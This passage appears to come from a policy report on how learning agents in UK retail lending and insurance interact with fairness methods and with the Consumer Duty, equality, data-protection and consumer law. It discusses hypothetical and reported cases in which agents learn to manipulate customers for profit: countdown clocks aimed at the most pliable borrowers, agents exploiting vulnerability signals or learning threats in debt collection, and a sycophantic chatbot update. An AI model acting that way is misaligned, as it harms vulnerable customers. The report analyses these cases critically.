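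The best evidence on pricing comes from US mortgages. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared borrowers with equivalent credit risk by using loans for which government-backed bodies set the price of that risk. They found that Latinx and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates, costing them more than $450 million a year in total. The gaps at FinTech lenders were similar to those at other lenders for mortgages sold to the government-sponsored enterprises, but smaller for some government-insured loans.

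In the earlier working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated the gap at 0.079 percentage points for home purchases, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. They estimated the total at $765 million a year, so the total is sensitive to the method and sample. They also found that FinTech lenders did not discriminate when approving loans, so a firm checking only its approvals would have missed the gap.

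Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may set higher rates where competition is weak or for borrowers who shop around less, but their comparison of rates does not test this directly. Borrowers can also pay a fee upfront for a lower rate, so part of a gap in rates may reflect different choices about fees. The study also does not show that any of the lenders used an agent that learned from customers' responses.

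### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, a model can learn from. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels.

Suppose a lender makes £100 on each repaid loan and loses £900 on each default, so it breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay. It lends to a group only if the group's observed repayment rate is at least 90%. Two groups each have a true repayment rate of 93%, but the lender has made 400 loans to the larger group and only 25 to the smaller one.

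The smaller group falls below the bar if three or more of its 25 borrowers default, since 22 out of 25 is 88%. The chance of this is

1 − 0.93²⁵ − 25 × 0.07 × 0.93²⁴ − 300 × 0.07² × 0.93²³ ≈ 25%

The subtracted terms are the chances of no defaults, one default and two defaults. The larger group falls below the threshold only if 41 or more of its 400 borrowers default. The expected number is 28, and the chance of 41 or more is about 1%.

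Once the lender stops lending to the smaller group, the group's record stays at 22 out of 25, however well its members would have repaid. The lender corrects an error in the group's favour because it keeps lending and learning from the results. A group that truly repays at 85% also has about a 25% chance of clearing the bar after 25 loans, but only about a 0.2% chance after 400. Checking more often makes the imbalance worse. If the lender checks after both 25 and 50 loans, the chance that it wrongly excludes the smaller group rises from 25% to 29%.

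The lender could instead exclude a group only when the data rule out a repayment rate of 90%. With 22 repayments out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 96% (a 95% confidence interval), so the lender would keep lending. This rule cuts the chance of wrongly excluding the smaller group after 25 loans to less than 1%. But it also makes the lender slower to stop unprofitable lending. Each loan to the group that repays at 85% loses £50 on average, and after 25 loans the lender would exclude that group only 16% of the time, compared with 75% under the simple bar.

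*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied a stronger feedback loop and named loan decisions as a parallel case. In its model, a police force sends an officer to one of two areas each day, and the chance of choosing an area is its share of the crimes recorded so far. The officer can record crime only in the area visited, so each recorded crime makes another visit there more likely. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the force eventually sends the officer only to the 11% area. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the initial records.

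In a simulation using figures from Oakland, California, a police force that allocated visits by the number of crimes it had previously found in each area ended up sending all its visits to an area that should have received 56.7% of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. A bank's agent would create the same loop if it allocated loan offers by the number of past acceptances in each customer segment. Dividing acceptances by offers avoids this particular error, but the agent can still wrongly stop making offers to a small segment.

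Ensign and colleagues corrected the feedback loop by discounting records from places that the police visited often. If 90% of visits go to one area, the force discards nine in ten of the crimes its officers find there. In the simulations, this brought each area's share of visits close to its share of true crime. A lender can't use this method to restore lending to a group it has stopped lending to altogether, because it has no new records from that group to reweight.

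### What exploration repairs and who pays for it

Exploration would give the smaller group a chance to qualify for loans again. Suppose 1,000 of its members apply each year and the lender approves 5% of them at random. If 22 of the group's 25 past loans were repaid and its true repayment rate is 93%, the 50 new loans have a 73% chance of raising its observed rate above the approval threshold.

The lender would expect to earn £1,500 on the 50 loans, an average of £30 each. If it continued to exclude the group, it would forgo the £30,000 it could expect to earn by lending to all 1,000 applicants. But it doesn't know the group's true repayment rate in advance. If that rate is 85%, the lender should expect to lose £2,500 on the trial, and seven or eight of the 50 borrowers will probably default and damage their credit records. Charging the whole group a higher interest rate to fund the trial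 would make its members pay for the lender's lack of data.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) concludes from a model of credit-score thresholds that, without exploration, a lender can set its threshold too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

Commercial lenders sometimes approve people at random. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a trial of 46,937 new applicants to a digital lender in Nigeria. The lender automatically approved half of those in the trial, or 4% of all its new applicants, whatever their credit score. The maximum first loan ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75, which limited the damage from any one default. A lender offering £10,000 car loans could not copy this design without risking serious harm to itself and its borrowers.

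In debt collection, random trials may cost less because the lender has already made the loans. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for testing collection policies, compared an existing policy with a version that chose at random 8% of the time. Over nine months, the random choices lowered the policy's score by about 0.5%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. The comparison leaves out the effect on cash from full settlements. Even when the average loss is small, a debtor who receives the wrong treatment can be badly harmed.

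How a lender explores also affects which customers bear the losses. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), which is not about lending, compares open-ended exploration with experiments on a fixed budget. Open-ended exploration puts no upper limit on the loss, which can fall on anyone at any time. An experiment affects a known sample for a set period and caps the loss predicted by the operator's simulator. A lender that runs an experiment therefore knows whom to monitor and, if necessary, compensate, but the actual loss may exceed the cap if the simulator is wrong.

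### Fairness criteria applied to one set of applicants

Even after repairing the data, a lender must decide what equal treatment means. Suppose 10,000 people from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller group apply for the same loan. In both groups, 90% of strong applicants would repay, as would 60% of fair applicants and 20% of weak ones. The larger group has 5,000 strong applicants and 5,000 fair ones, while the smaller group has 200 strong, 200 fair and 600 weak. Overall, 75% of the larger group and 42% of the smaller group would repay.

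This lender makes £100 on each repaid loan and loses £400 on each default, so it breaks even at 80% and would choose to approve only strong applicants. In the larger group, it would then approve 50% of all applicants and 60% of those who would repay. Three common criteria judge its treatment of the smaller group:

- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates.
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay.
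- **Predictive parity** requires equal repayment rates among the people approved.

The table shows the most profitable policy under each criterion. All three policies treat the larger group the same way. The score column gives the average change in credit score across the whole smaller group, assuming a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150.

| Criterion met | Smaller group approved | Its good payers approved | Repayment among its borrowers | Its average score change | Lender's total profit |
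|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity (one cut-off for all) | 20% | 43% | 90% | +10.5 | £260,000 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 76% | 64% | −3.0 | £210,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 32% | 60% | 79% | +8.7 | £248,000 |

No policy except refusing everyone can meet all three criteria here. The share of good payers approved equals the approval rate, times the repayment rate among borrowers, divided by the share of applicants who would repay. That last share is 75% in one group and 42% in the other, so if the approval and repayment rates are the same in both groups, the shares of good payers approved must differ. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, note a related conflict between equal error rates and calibration, which means that a given score implies the same repayment rate in every group.

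The lender can also choose how to meet a fairness criterion. If the two groups were the same size, the most profitable way to achieve demographic parity would be to cut the higher approval rate to 20%, which would not help the group with the lower rate.

The score changes in the example use Liu and colleagues' assumptions, under which a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. They applied these assumptions to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, but equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered the average, because the lender was so cautious that even the extra loans went to people who would probably repay.

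The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not affect the applicant's score. It therefore leaves out applicants who turn to a more expensive lender after being refused. Liu and colleagues also show that the criteria are less likely to cause harm when the lender underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. The group excluded after 25 loans is underestimated in this way, so the findings are not a reason to avoid lending to it again.

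A firm needs to know how loans affect borrowers before it can choose a criterion on these grounds. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns these effects from records of what followed earlier decisions, so the firm does not need a formula for them. The records must include an outcome that matters to borrowers, such as their savings rate.

### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

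Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Under the single cut-off, 240 good payers in the smaller group receive no loan. The lender can identify only the 180 good payers it approved, so it would calculate a 100% approval rate for good payers in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure always shows zero disparity when a lender calculates it only from the people it accepted.

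Their own method trains a model to predict the missing outcomes and gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. It also penalises a policy that separates accepted and refused applicants too sharply. The agent therefore approves some riskier applicants, whose repayments show whether the predictions are right.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated borrowers with credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rose by one after a repayment and fell by one after a default. An agent trained only for profit approved good payers at rates that differed between groups by 38 percentage points. Three existing fairness methods, which measured disparity only among accepted applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method cut the gap to 3 points, slightly below the 5 points for an agent with access to everyone's true outcomes.

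The lender's total fell 23%, from 1,625 to 1,246. These totals appear to include the 1,000 units each agent started with. If so, the amount earned fell 61%, from about 625 to 246. A more cautious version, which never approved anyone whose chance of approval was below 25%, earned about 326 and kept the gap at 5 points. This suggests that a lender may not need to take chances on its riskiest applicants. These results come from a simulation with very simple rules for how scores change. The method also still has to explore, which the researchers acknowledge may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences.

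### How fairness constraints slow learning

A fairness constraint that applies only to the final policy allows unfair treatment while the agent is learning. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) sets a stricter condition for bandits. With high probability, the agent must get through every round without favouring an applicant with a lower expected reward for the lender over one with a higher expected reward.

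Even a profit-seeking lender would not necessarily do this, because it does not know at the start who is more likely to repay. Suppose it estimates repayment rates of 92–97% for group A, 88–93% for group B and 84–89% for group C. A and B might repay at the same rate, so the agent has to choose between them at random, and the same applies to B and C. It must therefore give all three groups an equal chance, although the ranges for A and C don't overlap. An ordinary bandit could already favour A, or try B more often to learn about it.

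With k groups, an ordinary bandit needs a number of rounds proportional to k to produce reasonably good results. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair bandit needs a number that grows with k³, so going from five groups to ten multiplies the learning time by about eight instead of two. When the agent uses details of each applicant, the learning time depends on how those details predict repayment. It is manageable if repayment depends on a weighted sum of the details, but it can grow exponentially if repayment requires an unknown combination of conditions, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults.

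Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the condition to full RL, judging actions by their long-term reward. In their hardest example, the agent moves along a chain of n states. One action takes it a step forward, the other sends it back to the start, and only the last state might give a higher reward. Until the agent knows whether it does, the two actions might be equally good, so the agent must choose between them at random. The chance of moving forward 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

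Jabbari and colleagues also propose a looser condition that bars the agent only from favouring a substantially worse action. Under this condition, learning time grows much more slowly with the number of states but still exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This term is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. These are worst-case results, and an agent with a few actions and good past data may learn much faster. Pricing involves a similar trade-off. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) proves a lower bound on the cost of learning demand when a seller must also control the price gap between two groups.

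The bigger problem for retail finance is that both conditions define merit by the lender's reward. In the earlier refinancing example, the smaller loan was worth more to the lender because it led to repeat borrowing. Under the exact condition in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent could not favour the larger loan, even if it suited the customer better. The conditions also permit large differences in average treatment between groups. They protect applicants while the agent is uncertain which actions earn more reward, but they can't correct a reward that rises with customer inertia or repeat borrowing.

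### Measuring disparity without group data

Firms often lack the data to compare groups, because they have not asked customers about characteristics such as ethnicity. US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' ethnicity and race, which helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from the US. The Financial Services Consumer Panel recommended that the FCA investigate bias itself, because only the FCA can require firms to hand over the relevant data.

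A firm can estimate group membership from names or postcodes, but errors make disparities look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the firm puts 20% of each into the wrong one, the £24 price gap in the earlier example would appear as £14.40. A firm that allowed gaps of up to £15 would wrongly conclude that the gap was within its limit. Errors are worse for a small group, because even a low error rate in a much larger group can mean that many of the people counted in the small group don't belong to it.

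Surveying a random sample of customers gives better data if enough of them answer. The firm can keep the answers away from the agent and use them only to compare prices, approvals and later outcomes. People who distrust the firm may be less likely to reply, so the firm should check whether response rates differ between areas or products. The sample also has to include people the agent refused or never contacted. If the agent stopped advertising the firm's cheapest loan in one district, a survey of that loan's current borrowers won't reveal who missed out.

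## Applying conduct and equality rules in retail finance

In the UK, conduct rules, equality law, data-protection law and consumer law cover what a firm does to its customers, whether an employee or an agent chose the action. There are no separate rules for agents that learn from customer responses. A firm can break most of the existing rules without intending the result, so a lender can be liable simply because its agent's behaviour has drifted.

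### What the Consumer Duty requires

The Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for closed ones. In February 2026 the FCA restated the Duty's main requirements on a new webpage, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) summarise. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also deliver good outcomes in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

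The requirement to act in good faith limits how an agent may get customers to respond. The FCA's Handbook gives examples of bad faith, such as exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand, and taking advantage of someone's vulnerability in a way that is likely to cause detriment. A reviewer has to check both the agent's policy and each message for bad faith. A loan reminder may be harmless if every customer gets it at noon, but not if the agent has learned to send it at 2 a.m. to the people most likely to borrow on impulse at that hour.

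The foreseeable-harm rule depends on what the firm knew or could reasonably have known at the time. Using an agent makes more harm foreseeable because the firm holds a record of how each kind of customer responds to each action. If a lender can see from its logs that customers who frequently check their balances accept an urgent offer four times as often as a plain one, it has reason to find out why. The FCA's published experiments on trading apps and loan websites also make it harder to claim that the effects of prize draws or hidden terms were unforeseeable. The rule does not make firms responsible for every loss. For example, it does not cover a fall in the value of a fund whose risks the investor understood.

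Fair value means the price is reasonable compared with the benefits. Firms may charge groups different prices, but they must consider whether each group gets fair value. The lender in the earlier pricing example would struggle to justify the extra £80 it charged borrowers who didn't compare prices, and an average across all its borrowers would hide the problem.

Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, and act if they do. The FCA published a review of this monitoring on 27 July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. A firm that uses a learning agent also has to review outcomes often enough to keep up with retraining.

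Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA can fine the firm or require it to pay compensation. Named executives are also accountable under the Senior Managers Regime. *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, The Paypers' report on a November 2026 FCA statement, says that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress.

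### Vulnerable customers

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers identifies four drivers of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial shocks, and low capability, which includes limited financial knowledge. Vulnerability can come and go, so a label a firm gave a customer last year may now be wrong.

An agent can use the same signs of vulnerability to help customers or to pressure them. In October 2026 the FCA gave the example of a firm that kept a live list of vulnerability signals, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If the firm gave that list to an agent rewarded for acceptances, the agent could use it to find the customers who give in most easily. Hiding the list would not prevent the agent from finding them,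 so the firm has to check whether the agent puts more pressure on customers who show more of these signals.

The FCA lists excluding vulnerable consumers by default as poor practice, which counts against withholding all offers from anyone flagged as vulnerable. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warns against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without suitable testing. Detection errors may leave a bereaved customer arguing with a chatbot, or send someone wrongly flagged as vulnerable to a long telephone queue when they only wanted a balance transfer.

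### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits service providers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A good motive is no defence, and a firm can justify direct discrimination only on grounds of age. In the FCA's trading experiment, women responded more strongly than men to notifications and prize draws. If an agent inferred customers' sex and sent women more of these prompts because of it, and the prompts left women worse off, the firm could face a claim of direct sex discrimination.

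Indirect discrimination occurs when a firm applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the firm cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The £40 district surcharge described earlier could be an example. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove why a rule disadvantages their group. A customer challenging an opaque agent's decision can therefore rely on the pattern of results without explaining how the agent produced it. The firm then has to justify the rule, which is easier if the surcharge reflects the cost of car thefts than if it reflects how rarely people in the district switch insurer.

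The Act also limits how a firm may correct a disparity. Several of the fairness policies in the previous section used a different approval cut-off for each group. If a UK lender set cut-offs by ethnicity, two applicants with the same chance of repaying could get different decisions because of their ethnicity, which would probably be direct discrimination. The Act permits some proportionate measures to overcome a group's disadvantage, but a lender would need legal advice before relying on them. It would be safer to look for the rule or data gap that causes the disparity and fix it for all applicants.

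Disabled customers have further protection. Firms must make reasonable adjustments and plan for them before a particular customer asks. They must also justify treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from a disability, unless they did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known. For example, a customer with an anxiety disorder might check their balance twenty times a week, and an agent might respond with more pressure.

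The Act does not cover some of the people an agent is most likely to pressure. It has a broad exception for age in financial services, although any risk assessment that uses age must be based on relevant and reliable information. Low income is not a protected characteristic. If a UK lender reserved gentler debt collection for better-off borrowers, the Consumer Duty would still apply, but the lender might not break equality law unless the policy also disadvantaged a protected group.

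### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

UK data-protection law used to prohibit firms from letting software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as contracts and explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this prohibition from 5 February 2026. As safeguards, firms must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

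Refusing a loan would normally count as a significant decision. Adding an employee to the process takes the decision outside these rules only if their involvement is meaningful. Approving 400 of the agent's refusals a day, with no time to read the files, probably does not meet that test.

Exploration can make a decision harder for customers to contest. If the agent chose an interest rate at random to learn, no fact about the customer explains why they were offered 9.9% instead of 7.9%. The lender therefore needs to record which actions were exploratory, or its staff may later invent a reason.

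Choosing who receives an advert is less likely to count as a significant decision. In 2018 guidance, European data-protection authorities recognised an exception, such as when someone in financial difficulty is repeatedly targeted with adverts for high-interest loans. That guidance does not bind UK regulators. However, UK customers have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, so the agent must be able to stop profiling and targeting a customer who objects.

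The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, plans to publish guidance on agentic AI in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026). The article, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*, mainly concerns AI agents that act for consumers.

### The CMA's guidance and fines

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (published on 9 March 2026 and updated on 30 October) applies to all businesses that deal with consumers. A business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, train and test the agent to respect their rights, have a human check its work, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Speed is especially important if the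 agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

The guidance fits an agent that follows instructions better than one that learns. It suggests A/B testing as one way to evaluate performance, but OpenAI's A/B tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users liked it at first. The guidance also suggests refining prompts or workflows to fix a problem. If a debt-collection agent has learned to threaten customers because threats make them pay, a new prompt may suppress the threats for a while, but the next round of training could bring them back in different words.

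Since 6 April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine businesses for breaking consumer law without first going to court. According to Legal 500's *New CMA Fines For Consumer Law Breaches* (2026), the maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with a turnover of £2 million could be fined up to £300,000, and one with a turnover of £500 million up to £50 million. The article advises businesses to review practices such as false countdowns and other misleading claims of urgency.

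*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by mid-October 2026. Since April it had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. The six investigations it opened in that period concern companies such as Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline, but no financial firms. The FCA would normally lead on the conduct of a firm it regulates, so the CMA's record is of little help in predicting how a case involving a lender's agent would go.

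### The insurance precedent

British regulators have dealt with one case in which firms learned from customers' behaviour and used it against them. Home and motor insurers offered low prices to win new customers, then raised the price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Some used statistical models to predict who would renew anyway and charged those customers more. They could do this without RL by estimating the models from past renewals and updating them with each year's results.

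The FCA found that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average price for their level of risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. About one in three people paying high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability. Some insurers also made it hard to stop a policy from renewing automatically, which increased the inertia their models detected.

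From 1 January 2022, the FCA banned insurers from charging a renewing home or motor customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel. An agent can apply this limit to every quote:

renewal price(x, c) ≤ new-customer price(x, c)

Here x is the customer's risk and cover, and c is the sales channel. If a new customer would pay £300, an otherwise identical customer who has renewed five times can be charged no more than £300. A supervisor can check this from the insurer's records without knowing how its model works or what anyone intended.

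The FCA expected the changes to save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. In a 2025 evaluation, it found that the gap between new and renewing customers' prices had narrowed. The effect on the average price is harder to establish. Motor premiums rose by about a quarter in 2023, largely because claims had become more expensive, so simply comparing prices before and after the ban would be misleading. Customers who used to switch every year have lost some of the discounts that loyal customers were paying for.

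The ban also leaves a gap that an agent could find. It covers price differences between new and renewing customers, so an insurer could comply while charging customers in either group more if they seem unlikely to shop around. Those customers would then have to rely on other rules, including those on fair value, for protection.

Price walking was common even though insurers already had a general duty to treat customers fairly. This suggests that a broad principle may not stop a profitable practice until the regulator investigates it and writes a specific rule. The comparison with the Consumer Duty is limited, because the Duty is more demanding than the earlier principle and requires firms to look for poor outcomes themselves.

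### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

In his July 2026 review, Mills describes a risk similar to the targeted countdown clock. Firms already steer customers with defaults, prompts and friction. With AI, a firm could learn which works best on each person, adjust them in real time and use them at scale. Mills warns that this could exploit people's immediate circumstances or vulnerabilities more precisely than ordinary digital design and be harder to detect. A chat interface might seem neutral while the firm optimises it for sales, playing down a policy's exclusions or discouraging the customer from switching.

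Mills presents this as something AI could do and documents no case of a UK financial firm's agent doing it. The simulations and experiments described earlier make the risk credible but do not show how common the behaviour is.

The review also raises the problem of proxies for protected characteristics and vulnerability. Mills expects firms to be able to tell prices based on genuine risk from those based on patterns linked to disadvantage. A single model trained on profit combines what a customer costs with what the customer will put up with, so an agent that sets prices would have to estimate the two separately to meet this expectation.

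Mills concludes that the FCA has to look beyond individual firms and use AI to find patterns that no single firm can see. Suppose twenty lenders buy the same sales agent and each has 50 customers who react badly to it. Each lender might dismiss its 50 as noise, but a supervisor with data from all twenty would see 1,000.

The FCA published its promised paper on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA found that firms using AI well test outcomes across customers with different characteristics and monitor live results. *AI in UK Financial Services*, a summary by the National Law Review, reports that some firms assumed their AI's output was clear without checking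 whether different groups understood it. One firm, however, tested new wording for its complaint replies on a sample of consumers before using it.

The Paypers reports that the paper also criticises firms that added governance only after release or did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Both criticisms apply directly to agents that keep learning. The case studies are only examples, and copying them does not guarantee compliance.

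The FCA is already acting on six of the review's seven recommendations. One recommendation concerns agents that might compare loans or move savings for consumers. Mills suggests that an independent agent could filter out manipulative prompts, although a firm's systems might also manipulate the agent.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom, also concerns the consumer's agent and does not set rules for a lender's own sales agent. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the regulators' general position is that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. That position carries over to a lender's sales agent. The same four regulators' wider report on consumers and AI warns that agents that adapt to users could use personal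 data to steer them towards poorer outcomes for commercial gain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

### The urgent loan offer under UK rules

In the earlier example, the lender's agent learned to send a countdown clock only to the 500 customers who give in most easily, and the 200 who accepted lost £300 each. The legal outcome depends partly on whether the deadline is real.

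| Version of the offer | Consumer law | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that resets when it reaches zero | Banned, because the deadline is false | Breach |
| Real deadline for the 500 only | Possibly unfair, judged by its effect on the average member of that group | Very probably a breach |
| Real deadline for everyone | Probably lawful if the terms are clear | Probably a breach once the lender knows, or should know, about the losses |

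The agent learned the second version. If the other 9,500 customers can take the same loan without a deadline, the lender has no obvious commercial reason to impose one on the 500. The lender would see from its own logs that the clock mainly gets more of them to accept. This is strong evidence that the lender is exploiting a behavioural bias, contrary to the good-faith rule, even though no employee chose to do so.

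The Duty requires the lender to look at groups of customers as well as the total, so the lender could not rely on customers as a whole having gained. Saying it did not know about the harm could be reasonable in the first week, but not after months of data. The Duty also expects a firm that discovers it has caused foreseeable harm to put it right. Paying each of the 200 customers £300 would cover their losses. Fifty of the 500 would have accepted a plain offer and gained £100 each, so restoring the group to that position would cost £65,000.

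The outcome under equality law depends on who the 500 are. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 customers are disabled, and 200 of those are among the 500. Then 10% of disabled customers receive the clock, compared with 3.75% of the others. The lender would have to justify that difference, and extra sales would be a weak justification when it could send everyone the plain offer. If disabled customers were no more likely than others to receive the clock, a claim of indirect disability discrimination would probably fail, even though the 500 would have lost just as much.

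Data-protection law offers these customers less help. Sending them the offer may not count as a significant decision, and those who accept are unlikely to contest the decision to lend to them. Customers can object to marketing, but those easily swayed by a countdown clock may be among the least likely to do so.

The Consumer Duty therefore gives the 500 their best protection, and a lender can turn it into a written rule that the agent must not vary urgency, friction or the prominence of the terms according to how easily a customer is likely to give in. The agent may still vary the loan amount according to what the customer can afford, or send a reminder to someone who asked for one.

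### How EU law differs

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so a firm is not exempt just because the agent found the technique by itself. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

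The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income areas who are in dire financial situations. The urgent loan offer is a less certain case. A tendency to give in to pressure is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and a court might not regard a £300 loss as significant harm. The Consumer Duty has no such threshold, so it covers more cases, but it is less clear what it prohibits.

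The Act also classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers and users will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. They would probably cover an agent that sets credit limits, but might not cover one that only chooses the wording of an advert.

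The new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through each member state's legislation. Lenders must tell consumers when an offer is personalised by automated processing of their data. When a credit assessment is automated, borrowers can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The directive also prohibits lenders from granting credit unless the consumer has requested it and explicitly agreed to it. An agent that raises card limits by itself, like the simulated ones described earlier, would therefore need the customer's agreement first.

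### How US law differs

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, age and receipt of public assistance. It also requires them to tell applicants why they were refused. Regulators long treated the Act as covering lenders' rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, an effect known as disparate impact. In 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act.

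State law can still cover such cases. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that its AI lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A firm that lends across the US therefore needs to consider state law as well as federal policy.

Federal law on abusive practices fits the urgent loan offer better. It prohibits a financial firm from taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding or inability to protect their own interests. The consumer does not have to belong to a protected group. The protection the law gives depends on whether the CFPB or a state attorney general brings a case.

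In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. A broker whose agent earned reward for each trade would have had to deal with that incentive, because it set the broker's commission against the customer's returns. Firms objected that the proposal covered far too many tools, including simple ones, and that disclosing conflicts should often be enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

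### Whether existing UK rules are enough

The FCA is not currently asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500 reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers. Mills finds that the overall framework remains sound and notes that respondents wanted it clarified more than changed. The IFoA, the professional body for actuaries, also prefers broad principles to detailed rules. The urgent loan offer supports this position because the Consumer Duty already covers it, while a detailed ban on countdown clocks would not cover an agent that learned to use flattery instead.

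In January 2026, the Treasury Committee argued that the regulators' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are expected to do. The October paper followed from that recommendation but meets it only in part, because it offers illustrations and leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate.

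Which?, the consumer organisation, says in its response to the Mills Review that if every customer sees a different price or offer, nobody can easily tell whether they are being treated unfairly. A loyal insurance customer could at least compare a renewal notice with the price on a comparison site, but a borrower who is shown a countdown clock has no way of knowing that 95% of customers were not shown one.

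This objection is about detection, so a rule that covers every case on paper does not answer it. The Duty depends heavily on firms finding poor outcomes in their own data. In the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey, controls on data risk before release were more common than continuing monitoring and review. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, Legal 500 reports. The survey covers only participating firms, and only 2% of those answering in full had AI agents with broad autonomy, although an agent without broad autonomy can still send a countdown clock to the wrong people.

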